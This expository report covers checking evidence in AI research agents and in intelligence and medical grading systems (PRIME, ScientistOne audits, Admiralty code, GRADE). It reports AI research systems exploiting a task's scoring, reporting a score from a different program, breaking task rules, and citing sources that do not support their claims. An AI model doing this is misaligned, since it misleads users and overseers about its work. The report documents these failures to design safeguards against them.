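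Climate scientists already publish statements that fit this structure. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) quotes their estimates of climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. They have high confidence that it is likely between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C. A planner who required high confidence before building a sea wall could not rely on the 5°C limit.

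A Bayesian can reply that the second patient has more to gain from another test, and that ordinary Bayesian analysis already takes this into account. On this view, if no further test is possible, a doctor who treats the two patients differently is ignoring his own best estimate. Hill answers that under severe uncertainty the evidence doesn't justify a single estimate, so the doctor has none to ignore. The dispute therefore matters most for an agent that must decide now on thin evidence, since on either view an agent that can keep searching usually should.

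Caution also becomes dangerous if the agent assumes that doing nothing is safe. A rule that demanded more confidence as the stakes rose might withhold oseltamivir from patients with avian influenza because their lives were at risk. The agent has to evaluate giving and withholding a treatment over the same set of probabilities. Someone also has to set the cautiousness coefficient, because evidence about the drug cannot establish how cautious the user wants the agent to be. In Hill's account, the coefficient reflects the decision-maker's attitudes, much as a utility function reflects desires.

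## Tracing claims and enforcing checks by rule

An agent that uses probabilities needs priors and estimates of source reliability. If it supplies these itself, it is grading the evidence for its own conclusions, and it can usually find numbers that suit its draft. Some designers would therefore move this job from the model to the surrounding software, which would keep the record of evidence and let the agent use a claim only when that record shows a traceable source and a passed check.

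In *ResearchLoop*, Xia and Wang (2026) give three reasons for keeping the list of claims outside the agent. An agent that keeps its own list can rewrite it to match its report. It may also lose the list when the conversation ends, or drop the rejected claims when it condenses its notes. Nobody can later find out from such a list who changed a claim's status, or on what evidence. Their software keeps the list in project files, where blocked and contradicted claims stay visible beside the admitted ones.

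Such a record would have helped in 2002, when analysts of Iraq's weapons kept using a report from a known fabricator. Software that linked every judgement to its sources could have flagged the affected judgements the day the fabricator notice came out.

A full system of this kind has four parts: a record that links each claim to a passage or result, fixed rules that assign labels, a verifier separate from the writer, and acceptance criteria written before anyone sees the results. Prompting an agent to verify its sources or having a second agent read its report is weaker, because a model still decides what to let through.

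### Linking claims to passages

Rasheed and colleagues call research auditable only if checking it takes far less effort than producing it. They propose four measures. Coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source. Soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim. Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports. Audit effort is the time an expert needs to check a claim.

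Coverage can be perfect while soundness is poor. Suppose the agent writes four sentences about the hypothetical drug and links each to the conference abstract, so coverage is 100%. If two sentences give the trial's figures and the other two say that the drug works and is safe, soundness is 50%, because the abstract supports only the first two.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a similar pattern in 14 models. They gave research agents questions from a set of 130, extracted the cited sentences from the agents' reports, fetched the cited pages and had a model judge whether each page supported its sentence. For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences for these models, and 24% to 51% for the three open models.

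The share of supported sentences fell when the models searched more. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 cut it from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked.

Some of these failures may come from the method. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may have included some it wasn't meant to support. The judge also counted "uncertain" as a failure, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. Newer models have since replaced those tested. Still, a gate that tested only links would have let through nearly all of these citations, including the unsupported ones.

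A system can also link each claim to its evidence before writing the sentence. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that runs computing experiments and writes papers about them. The system starts with an outline that tags every factual claim with a pointer to a line in a log, a score file or a retrieved paper. Ordinary code checks that the tagged item exists and that the reported score matches the recorded one. A model then checks for overclaiming, and the system turns the outline into prose. Paraphrasing can change a claim, so a separate verifier checks the finished draft against the same sources. According to *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's later account of the project, if a claim goes further than its evidence, the system restates it more cautiously rather than simply deleting it.

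The team audited 75 papers on five problems in computer systems, 15 each from ScientistOne and four other research systems. They left one problem out of the score check because its scores depend on the hardware.

| System | Reported score reproduced | Solution broke the task's rules | References that don't exist | Method section matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
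| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Some of the faults were gross. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Others would fool a careful reader. AI Scientist-v2 submitted a program that scored 22.79 but reported 25.39, a figure from a different version of the program. (Most of its ten rule violations came from a poor fit between the system and the benchmark.)

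The same team built ScientistOne and the audit, which probably helped ScientistOne's results. People confirmed the flagged scores, rule violations and references, but nobody measured how many faults the audit missed. It missed at least one in ScientistOne's own work, where a program exploited a gap in one task's scoring. Only one of five model judges flagged the program, and the table counts it as clean. The reference check covers only whether a cited paper exists, and Onweller and colleagues' results suggest that this is the easy part. ScientistOne's verifier also let through exaggerated wording such as "near-optimal", because it had no number to compare with a log.

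### Refusing unsupported conclusions

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses software to stop an agent from reporting anything its checks don't justify. Before any checking starts, the software fixes one or more lists of conditions for each conclusion. Meeting every condition on any one list is enough to justify the conclusion. The software then records each condition as true, false or unknown, and it blocks a conclusion until the record satisfies every condition on one of its lists, or on a list for a stronger conclusion.

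A designer might let the agent claim that "the drug reduces admissions" if either of two conditions is met. The first is that two separate teams have run favourable trials. The second is that a single trial has a 95% interval that excludes zero effect, and the agent has read the full paper. The existing trial fails the second condition because its interval includes zero effect, but the agent could still look for another trial. Meanwhile, it can report the weaker conclusion that one trial of 120 patients recorded fewer admissions.

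Khosravi and Huo tested the idea on 480 tasks built from public records, such as drug recalls and trial registrations. The agent reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of tasks when it could only read the requirements, and on none with PRIME.

Refusal alone, though, left the agent with an average score of 30.1 for justified conclusions, out of a possible 59.2 on these tasks, because the agent often stopped before finding what it needed. The score rose to 45.5 when the software listed the routes that were still open, and to 59.2 when it also ran the remaining checks itself. A gate seems to work much better if it shows the agent what is missing.

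Khosravi and Huo warn that "authorization is not truth". They prove that, if the software records and displays results faithfully:

P(user sees a wrong conclusion) ≤ P(the rules are wrong) + P(a check returns a wrong result)

The second term was small in the 480 tasks because the checks only involved reading known fields in structured records. Khosravi and Huo accept that a plain script could do this. A research agent's checks often involve judging prose, which is much easier to get wrong.

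Rules of this kind can also control actions. Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues (2026), in *From Sandbox to Enforcement*, built a pipeline for malware reports from a sandbox, an isolated computer on which analysts run suspicious programs to see what they do. A fixed rule gives every item in a report one of three labels:

| Label | Evidence | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | At least one source besides the sandbox | Eligible for automatic blocking |
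| Attested | Sandbox only, but a behaviour or something it witnessed directly | An analyst reviews it |
| Observed | Sandbox only, and a passive trace such as an address the program contacted | Kept as background |

Software recomputes the label whenever someone reads the item, so new evidence can change it. This avoids the Admiralty code's problem of old grades that nobody revises.

In a test on 35 malware samples, 48 of 489 items qualified for automatic blocking. This figure is little evidence of accuracy, because the pipeline stopped at the gate without blocking anything, and nobody measured how many of the 48 items, or of the other 441, deserved blocking. Kekatos and colleagues point out that 34 of the 48 were file fingerprints found in MalwareBazaar, the public database that supplied the samples, so those matches were almost guaranteed. They count only the other 14, network addresses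 listed in a database called ThreatFox, as independent. Even those 14 may not be independent, because the lookups in both databases go to the same provider, abuse.ch, and whoever reported a sample to one may have reported its addresses to the other.

As a side effect of the rule, all 48 items were fingerprints or addresses, the only kinds of evidence the two databases list. Kekatos and colleagues consider these less durable than behaviours because attackers change them quickly.

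### Writing the criteria first

A check does little if the agent sets the threshold for passing after seeing the results. An agent that has just read about a 40% drop in admissions might decide that any drop of more than 25% counts as a benefit. If it had written beforehand that the confidence interval must exclude zero effect, the trial would have failed the check.

*HydroMind* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of such criteria in hydrology, the study of water and rivers. One agent, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, made all the research decisions on four open research questions, such as how a model should use recent measurements of a river's flow. The agent worked on each question under three set-ups. The first was Codex as supplied. The second added modelling tools that stored the settings and predictions of every run. The third also added a written research procedure, which required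 the agent to write a research design before running any model and to record every change to that design.

The researchers then recomputed each claimed difference from the agent's own files and read the code to see whether it had compared the right things.

| Set-up | Claims | Failed the recheck | Backed by the agent's own test, interval or decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 23 | 7 (30%) | 48% |
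| With modelling tools | 20 | 4 (20%) | 53% |
| With tools and research procedure | 41 | 2 (5%) | 83% |

All 13 failures were claims that one model or method was better or worse than another when the difference could have been chance. The tools improved record-keeping by making it easy to trace a number to the run that produced it, but this helped only a little because a traceable difference can still be due to chance.

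The agent wrote acceptance criteria before seeing the final results for all four questions when it used the procedure, and for none when it didn't. For the question on river measurements, it required a statistically significant improvement of at least 0.01 on a standard score of how closely predictions match real flows. The procedure also changed how the agent handled problems. When one model ran out of memory during training, the agent halved the batch size (the amount of data processed at once) for every model, repeated all nine training runs, and noted that the comparison would otherwise have been unfair.

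The fall from 30% to 5% is encouraging but rests on only 12 experiments with one model. Most of the failures came from a single question about water released from a reservoir, on which 6 of 9, 2 of 4 and 2 of 5 claims failed under the three set-ups. On the other three questions combined, 1 of 14, 2 of 16 and 0 of 36 claims failed. The procedure also produced nearly twice as many claims, so part of the lower rate may come from easier claims. Fang and colleagues both developed HydroMind and judged the claims.

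The recheck tested whether a claim followed from the agent's own data, not whether it would hold for other rivers. The procedure consists of written instructions, so the result is stronger support for writing criteria in advance than for using software to enforce them.

### Checking the verifier

A separate verifier also makes mistakes, and these need to be measured. *VerifiedLab* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured them for software that turns papers on perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon ones, into records with 97 fields. One model fills in the record, and another compares each value with an expert's, following written rules about which differences matter. For example, it should accept a chemical synonym or a compatible unit but reject a reversed ratio.

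The written rules led three proprietary verifiers to make nearly the same decisions as the experts. In three of four families of open models, the smallest model with the rules was more accurate than the largest without them.

However, nearly all the improvement came from verifiers that had been too strict, rejecting correct values because of how they were written. The rules did not help two models that accepted wrong values too readily. Yao and colleagues think this is because the rules describe equivalent values in more detail than non-equivalent ones. For a research agent, leniency is probably worse than strictness, because it lets false claims pass the check.

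Yao and colleagues then processed 10,258 papers and scored the accuracy of seven categories of field. The software lets agents use a category only if its score is high enough, so it withholds claims about how long the cells last, the least reliable category. The score resembles an Admiralty letter for a type of information. Like the letter, it describes an average, so an agent can't use it to determine whether a particular value is right.

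Two language models, not experts, judged the full database, and one of them had also extracted the data. The agents that use the database appear only in a demonstration with illustrative dialogue. Nobody yet knows whether holding back the weak categories makes an agent's conclusions more accurate.

Model judgements can also enter a rule-based system less visibly. In *EviGraph* (2026), software treats a piece of research as ready only if every claim it keeps has at least one complete chain of evidence with no weak link. But a language model extracts the claims and helps decide how reliable the links are, so the rule will accept a weak link if the model judges it sound.

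### Bad sources and copied ones

A claim can be fully traceable and still come from a bad source. Curveball's statements about mobile facilities were easy to trace to him, but nobody had vetted him. In the drug case, an agent could link "12 of the 60 treated patients were admitted" to the exact line of the abstract, and a verifier could confirm the match, even if the investigators had miscounted. Tracing shows a reader where to look for a mistake, but someone still has to check the source itself.

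Counting sources doesn't solve this problem. Under the malware rule, one further source is enough for the top label. An agent using that rule would label the drug trial's finding "corroborated" as soon as it found the sponsor's press release. The claim about mobile facilities in Iraq would also have passed, because Curveball was not its only source. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a false entry in a public database could similarly make a harmless address eligible for blocking.

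A better rule would count origins instead of documents. For malware, software could at least treat databases from one provider as one source. For news articles and press releases, an agent would have to work out who copied whom, which is the kind of judgement the rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

### True claims that fail the check

Strict checks also reject good evidence. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) used software to look up 5,514 references from 50 surveys of AI research, and the software classed 939 of them, or 17%, as "phantoms". By İlter's breakdown, 737 of these were real papers whose details the software had garbled when extracting text from PDFs, and only 48 looked like pure inventions. A check that deleted every phantom would have removed about 15 real papers for each invented one. Similarly, the three references counted as nonexistent in the AutoResearchClaw papers were all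 to one real paper, listed under the wrong title.

Model-based checkers can be worse. The Decoder reports that commercial models such as GPT-5.2 detect many forged citations but also flag nearly half of the legitimate ones. If one citation in a hundred is fake, a checker that caught every fake and flagged half of the legitimate ones would raise about 50 false alarms for each fake it found.

How strict a gate should be depends on the same harms and benefits as any threshold for acting, so one gate is unlikely to suit both a sentence in a report and an action. The malware pipeline requires corroboration only for automatic blocking, not for the summaries its language model writes. In the test, those summaries contained 437 statements. The software deleted the 12% that cited items that didn't exist, and it kept the 60% that cited nothing but marked them as unsupported. The remaining 28% cited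 real items, though the software didn't check whether those items supported the statements.

Keeping a doubtful claim visible gives a person the chance to find the evidence it lacks. An agent that works unattended has no one to do this, so it will lose every true claim the gate holds back unless it can find the missing evidence itself.

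## Whether trained people agree on grades, and whether grades predict what holds up

A gate that holds back weak claims relies on evidence grades. If two trained people grade the same evidence differently, whether a claim passes may depend on who graded it. If they agree but their grades have little to do with whether claims are true, the gate will repeat the same mistakes.

Researchers test grades for three properties. Agreement between raters means different people give the same evidence the same grade. Consistency within a rater means one person gives it the same grade on two occasions, or reads the grade the same way in two tasks. Accuracy means claims with better grades turn out to be true more often. An officer who rated every report B2 would be perfectly consistent, and would agree perfectly with any colleague who did the same, but an analyst could not use their grades to judge which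 reports were more likely to be true.

Disagreement between raters limits their accuracy. If each case has one correct grade, two raters who give different grades can't both be right, so if they disagree on a share *d* of cases, their average accuracy can't exceed 1 − *d*/2. For example, two raters who disagree on 40% of cases are right at most 80% of the time on average. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both raters can give the same wrong grade.

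### How kappa works

Raters sometimes agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each rater assigned each grade as often as they actually did, but at random.

Suppose Ana and Ben, the two raters in the drug case, each sort 100 bodies of evidence into "stronger" (high or moderate certainty) and "weaker" (low or very low).

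| | Ben: stronger | Ben: weaker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: stronger | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Ana: weaker | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 70 cases. By chance they would both say "stronger" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and both say "weaker" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so *p*ₑ is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. By a common convention, values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect".

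Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate 90 of the 100 cases stronger, and they agree on 84 cases, 82 stronger and 2 weaker. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. The low figure is fair because each rated ten cases weaker, but they agreed on only two of those. If one rater gives every case the same grade, the observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance, and researchers usually report the plain percentage instead.

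Some studies use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. A common weight for two grades *i* and *j* on a scale with *k* levels is 1 − ((*i* − *j*) ÷ (*k* − 1))². On GRADE's four levels, raters one level apart get 0.89 of full credit, raters two levels apart get 0.56, and raters three levels apart ("high" against "very low") get none. A weighted kappa of 0.79 therefore can't be compared directly with an unweighted kappa of 0.44.

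### The Admiralty code

Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the ratings that American officers gave to reports in an army field exercise in 1968. The letter and the number matched (A1, B2, C3 and so on) in 87% of the ratings, and 74% of all ratings were B2 (summarised in Samet, 1975, *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*).

Officers can have good reason to give matching codes. As Samet points out, when an officer knows nothing else about a report, the source's record is the best available guide to whether it is true. But about three-quarters of the rated reports were B2. Two officers who each assigned B2 at random at that rate would both choose it for 55% of reports, so high raw agreement between them would mean little.

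In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course graded reports for which their instructors had a correct answer. Their letter grades differed from the instructors' about one time in seven, and their number grades about half the time. A flow diagram that broke the decision into simple steps did not help.

Samet asked 37 army captains, all near the end of an intelligence course, to state the probability that a report with a given grade was true. Each captain gave similar answers when asked again two weeks later, but the captains differed widely from one another. For "fairly reliable", a C, their figures ran from 40% to 80%. If the threshold for acting on a report were 60%, some of them would act on a C and others wouldn't.

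The captains agreed much more closely on how the grades ranked. When Samet ranked the 25 combinations from A1 to E5 by the probabilities each captain had given, the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89. The code therefore seems better suited to deciding which report to read first than to deciding whether a report is good enough to act on. These results may overstate how well officers in general agree, because Samet had already excluded 12 of the 49 who attended both sessions for giving incoherent answers.

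The captains gave more weight to the number (credibility) than to the letter (reliability). A one-step drop in credibility lowered their estimates about as much as a two-step drop in reliability. On average, they gave a contradicted report from the best kind of source (A5) a 38% chance of being true, and a confirmed report from the worst kind (E1) a 75% chance. Only ten of the 37 captains treated the two scales as independent. The rest expected a report's letter to go with the matching number, and 24 of the 37 said they couldn't truly judge the two separately.

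Consistency over time is also easier to achieve than consistency between tasks. In another of Samet's tasks, captains saw two codes, such as A3 and C1, and chose the report more likely to be true. A captain who chose A3 should also have given A3 the higher probability. Later researchers, citing Samet's work, reported that officers' answers failed this test in a third of cases, because the two probabilities were either equal or the wrong way round.

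Samet recommended replacing both ratings with one probability that a report is true. He still wanted to keep a running record of each source's reliability, to help manage collection and to fall back on when nothing else is known about a report. Twenty-one of the captains favoured a single scale and 16 opposed it. Most of the captains blamed the code's problems on officers rather than on the scales.

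### A finding that depended on the scoring rule

Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu reported in 2023 that analysts who judged the same codes twice were less consistent on codes that pair a high rating with a low one, such as A5, than on codes such as A1 or E5. Two larger experiments have since cast doubt on that finding. One tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts, and the other tested 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States, few of whom had seen the code before.

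The participants saw codes without any reports. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice except the one about trustworthiness.

The earlier result depended heavily on how the researchers had measured inconsistency. Their formula tended to give smaller errors when a person's two answers were near 0 or 100. People give their most extreme answers for A1 and E5, so the formula gave matching codes an advantage. Under a new formula without that advantage, both groups were most consistent on partly mismatched codes such as A3 and C1, and the analysts were least consistent on matching codes. On the 2023 data, the new formula gave average errors of 0.20 for partly mismatched codes, 0.23 for A5 and E1, and 0.30 for matching codes.

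The reversal isn't conclusive either, because the new formula is slightly biased the other way and penalises extreme answers. A fairer comparison uses codes that all get middling answers. In the 2023 data, the error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. The original theory predicts this order, but only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. It is still unclear whether mixed codes are harder to read.

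The experiments showed clearly that the wording of the question matters. The analysts rated an E1 as more likely to be accurate than an A5, but the A5 as more trustworthy. The researchers had asked about the trustworthiness of the information, not of the source, yet the word still drew attention to the source. Members of the public also rated the A5 as more trustworthy, but their accuracy ratings for the two did not differ significantly. A designer who wants an agent to weigh a report by its chance of being true should therefore ask for that chance and avoid the word "trustworthy", at least if people will check the answers.

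Analysts and the public gave broadly similar answers. Training in the code may have little effect, or the analysts may not have been expert in it, since only 62% said they were familiar with the scales.

### GRADE

In *From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012), pairs of experienced reviewers graded the evidence in three systematic reviews, each reviewer working alone. The table gives kappa where it was informative and percentage agreement elsewhere.

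| | Bronchiolitis (51 ratings) | Torn shoulder tendons (24 ratings) | Pain after hip fracture (36 ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% agreed | 0.06 |
| Inconsistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Indirectness | 41% agreed | 100% agreed | 100% agreed |
| Imprecision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall certainty | 0.44 | 58% agreed | 0.18 |

For the shoulder review, the two reviewers gave different overall levels in 42% of cases. If each case had one correct level, the reviewers were right at most 79% of the time on average.

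Agreement on inconsistency was high in two of the reviews, apparently because the raters relied heavily on I². As a rough guide, they called results inconsistent if I² was above 50% and consistent if it was below 20%. Two people who look at the same number will usually agree, but they can both be wrong because I² can be misleading, as it was for the painkilling injections after knee surgery.

The raters had trouble judging imprecision because they had no accepted figure for the smallest benefit that matters to patients, which is also why Ana and Ben disagreed. Some comparisons had no pooled estimate, and so no single interval to judge. Raters disagreed, too, about when to use the lowest grade. Some thought that any evidence deserved at least "low" and kept "very low" for questions with no evidence. Reading the trials more carefully would not settle that dispute, because it is about what the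 words mean.

The study is from 2012, and Core GRADE now gives firmer advice on several of these points. It also had only four raters, who did not assess publication bias. But all four had at least four years' experience of systematic reviews and had read the guidance, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the low figures.

A more rigid procedure can produce much better agreement. In *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015) tested a tool in which a person answers a checklist of factual questions about a review, and software then works out how probable each GRADE level is. Two people used it independently on 28 meta-analyses (pooled results of several trials) and reached a weighted kappa of 0.79 for the overall level. They agreed completely on risk of bias and imprecision.

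A reviewer who had never used GRADE then applied the tool to 15 reviews, and a long-standing member of the GRADE Working Group graded the same reviews in the usual way. The weighted kappa between their grades was 0.11. It rose to 0.35 after the researchers adjusted the software, but they had first looked at the disagreements on these 15 reviews, so 0.35 probably overstates how well the tool would match an expert on new reviews.

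Several of the disagreements seem to have arisen because the expert ignored flaws too small to lower the rating by a whole level, whereas the software added up small flaws until together they lowered it. The study doesn't show which approach was right. A body of evidence with five minor problems may well deserve less trust than one with none, and GRADE's whole-level steps make that difference hard to express. A team that measured only agreement between the tool's users would have thought the tool nearly solved the problem, and would have missed how far its ratings were from an expert's.

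Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) summarise the wider literature in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*. Agreement on the overall level probably ranges from fair to substantial, depending on the raters' experience, the number of raters and the criterion they are judging. In one study the paper cites, raters were most consistent on imprecision and risk of bias, while indirectness needed the most judgement. Hartling and colleagues found nearly the opposite for imprecision. The most difficult criterion seems to vary with the review and the team, so a single kappa for "GRADE" would be misleading.

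### Directive 203

ODNI, the office that issued Directive 203, uses the directive's standards both to guide report writers and to grade finished reports. Evaluators mark a report on each standard, and for most standards the scale runs from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent"). Researchers have measured agreement on these marks with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between reports rather than between raters. Values below 0.40 count as poor agreement and values above 0.75 as excellent.

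In experiments by Marcoci and two colleagues, postgraduate students graded reports on invented intelligence problems. Among students whose only training was reading the scale, the correlation between their grades was 0.294. Other students first practised on a sample report in small groups until they agreed how to mark it, which took about 45 minutes. The correlation between their grades was 0.612.

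The improvement is uncertain. The second figure comes from only ten reports, and its 95% interval runs from below zero to 0.89. The researchers also chose the reports on which the first group agreed least. Some of that disagreement was probably chance, so agreement on those reports would have tended to rise even without training. The average gap between two raters' total scores on the same report fell only from 5.6 points to 4.1.

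Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, ran a larger test, in which 15 raters each marked the same 64 reports after two hours of training. The correlation was 0.366 for a single rater, 0.608 for the average of three and 0.897 for the average of all 15. This is about what theory predicts. If one rater's reliability is *ρ* and raters make independent errors, the reliability of an average of *k* raters is:

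*kρ* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

With *ρ* at 0.366, the formula gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for 15.

Raters disagreed more about the standard on charts and other visuals than about any other, and it had little to do with the rest of the scale. Without it, three raters reached an agreement score of 0.759, nearly the same as six raters using the full scale.

Averaging raters' scores removes only the errors they don't share. In a discussion afterwards, the raters complained that the scale encouraged box-ticking. One said it rewarded authors "just putting headings and separating information". If all 15 raters gave marks for headings, their average would be highly reliable, but it would measure the use of headings instead of what the scale was meant to measure.

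van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, an assessment by a member of the same research project, explains why this is hard to rule out. To find out whether the scale measures good analysis, one would need an independent measure of good analysis to compare it with, and there isn't one. In Marcoci's experiments, the substitute was the opinion of the project's own members. The untrained students' scores had a correlation of only 0.293 with it.

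If an evaluator adds up the marks, a report with terrible logic can also score well by being excellent at everything else. Van Gelder prefers rules, such as requiring excellent reasoning before a report can be rated excellent overall. An agent that averages several quality scores into one can likewise give a high score despite a serious flaw.

### Whether better grades go with truer claims

If GRADE raters are very confident that an estimate is close to the truth, later trials should seldom change it much. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, tested this prediction on a version of GRADE that an American health agency uses. They started with estimates from Cochrane systematic reviews whose authors had rated the evidence high, and treated these estimates as close to the truth. They then graded 160 bodies of evidence as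 they stood before later studies arrived, and checked whether each estimate stayed stable as those studies came in.

Two researchers graded every body of evidence, with moderate agreement (0.56). Gartlehner and colleagues' final ratings were 17 high, 68 moderate, 51 low and 24 very low.

The grades predicted stability only slightly better than chance. GRADE's C-index was between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on how the researchers defined stability. The C-index is the probability that a randomly chosen estimate that stayed stable had a better grade than one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

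They also compared the results with a survey that asked people who write and use systematic reviews how often they expected estimates at each level to hold up. Estimates rated high were less stable than these people expected, and estimates rated low or very low were more stable. Only estimates rated moderate held up about as often as expected. A reader who treated high-rated estimates as settled and ignored very low-rated ones would therefore have trusted the first group too much and the second too little.

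One reason not to dismiss GRADE on this evidence is that all 160 cases concerned questions that researchers kept studying until the evidence was strong. This excludes treatments that looked promising in one poor trial and then disappeared, which are the cases where a low rating is most useful. Noisy grading and frequent ties also push the C-index towards 0.5. An estimate can also stay stable for years without being true if every new trial repeats the same flaw. Still, the result is a good reason to check any probabilities assigned to GRADE's levels against actual outcomes before using them to predict whether a finding will last.

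Intelligence judgements raise a different difficulty, because most concern single events. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who estimates a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. Nobody can tell from that one battle whether the general judged badly or was unlucky. The usual solution is to collect many forecasts made at 70% and check whether about 70% came true.

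Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, describes how David Mandel and Alan Barnes measured the accuracy of forecasts about the Middle East and Africa by Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. The two researchers report in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that the forecasts were usually right and that the analysts were underconfident: events they called likely happened even more often than they said. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling what would happen from what wouldn't. An organisation can easily correct this kind of underconfidence by moving its published forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, as far as its record suggests, but only if it has kept numerical forecasts and outcomes to compare.

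Many organisations haven't measured the accuracy of their forecasts. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, say that many people in the American agencies resist measuring accuracy and would rather have reviewers criticise the analysis. Verbal forecasts are also hard to score, as Mandel's criticism of the prediction market comparison showed.

### Whether careful analysis is more accurate

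Accurate forecasts don't show that following analytic standards made them accurate. Manger and van der Weide (2025) tested that link directly in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*. They took 105 assessments that trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces wrote between 2018 and 2023, scored each for rigor on the American rating scale, and compared the scores with what later happened.

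More rigorous assessments more often predicted events successfully, but rigour correlated only weakly with the precision of the stated probabilities. Assessments that gave a 50% chance and assessments that proved wrong were both less rigorous than successful predictions. Manger and van der Weide suggest that the many 50% assessments may have weakened the correlation, or that the American scale may not suit other countries' analysts.

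The result is encouraging for Directive 203, since Marcoci and van Gelder thought this kind of evidence was missing. But it doesn't show that the standards caused the success. Talented trainees probably write better-argued assessments and also make better forecasts, and easy questions make both tasks easier.

Contrary evidence comes from an experiment on *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a technique in which an analyst lists rival explanations and judges each piece of evidence against all of them. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* compared two groups of analysts from the same intake, one that had just learned the technique and used it, and one that had not been trained in it. The group using the technique was better at judging how useful each piece of information was, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate and less coherent than the other group's.

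Better grading of evidence does not automatically lead to better conclusions, because an analyst can grade each item well and still combine the items badly. Adjusting the analysts' answers afterwards to obey the rules of probability did more good. This adjustment was the first step of a procedure that cut the average error by 61%.

Coarse grades can also lose some of the accuracy in people's judgments. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events to the categories that verbal scales use, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

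The Brier score measures this loss. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the average score gets worse by (*p* − *q*)². In Directive 203, "likely" covers 55% to 80%, with a midpoint of 67.5%. A reader who uses the midpoint when the correct forecast is 57% adds about 0.011 to the expected score, but almost nothing when the correct forecast is 67%. These losses are small, but an agent that rounds its estimate at every step of a long task repeats them. The argument applies only to people or software whose finer distinctions are informative, as the forecasters' were.

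None of the experiments on the Admiralty code described here checked whether reports with better codes were true more often. If 80% of B2 reports and 70% of C3 reports were true, a researcher would need about 290 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the formula that gives GRADE's optimal information size. Collecting that many reports and checking whether each one was true might take an intelligence service years. A research agent that logged its grades could do it much sooner for claims that someone later settles, such as whether a company filed for bankruptcy.

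### The value of reasons that others can inspect

Defenders of grading can accept most of these results and still argue that grades are useful because raters explain them. On this view, a grade that raters dispute, with reasons, is more useful than one they agree on without giving any. Both Llewellyn and colleagues and Šuster and colleagues describe transparency as a major advantage of GRADE, since a rater has to give a reason for each downgrade. ODNI's evaluators also write comments explaining their marks.

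The checklist study provides some support. The researchers could trace three of the disagreements between the software and the expert on risk of bias to a single rule. The expert marked evidence down when a paper didn't fully report its methods, but the software did not. After they changed the software, agreement on risk of bias rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Nobody could have found that cause by comparing only the grades, such as a B2 and a C3. In the drug case, too, Ana's and Ben's notes would show that they read the trial the same way and differ only about how many admissions matter.

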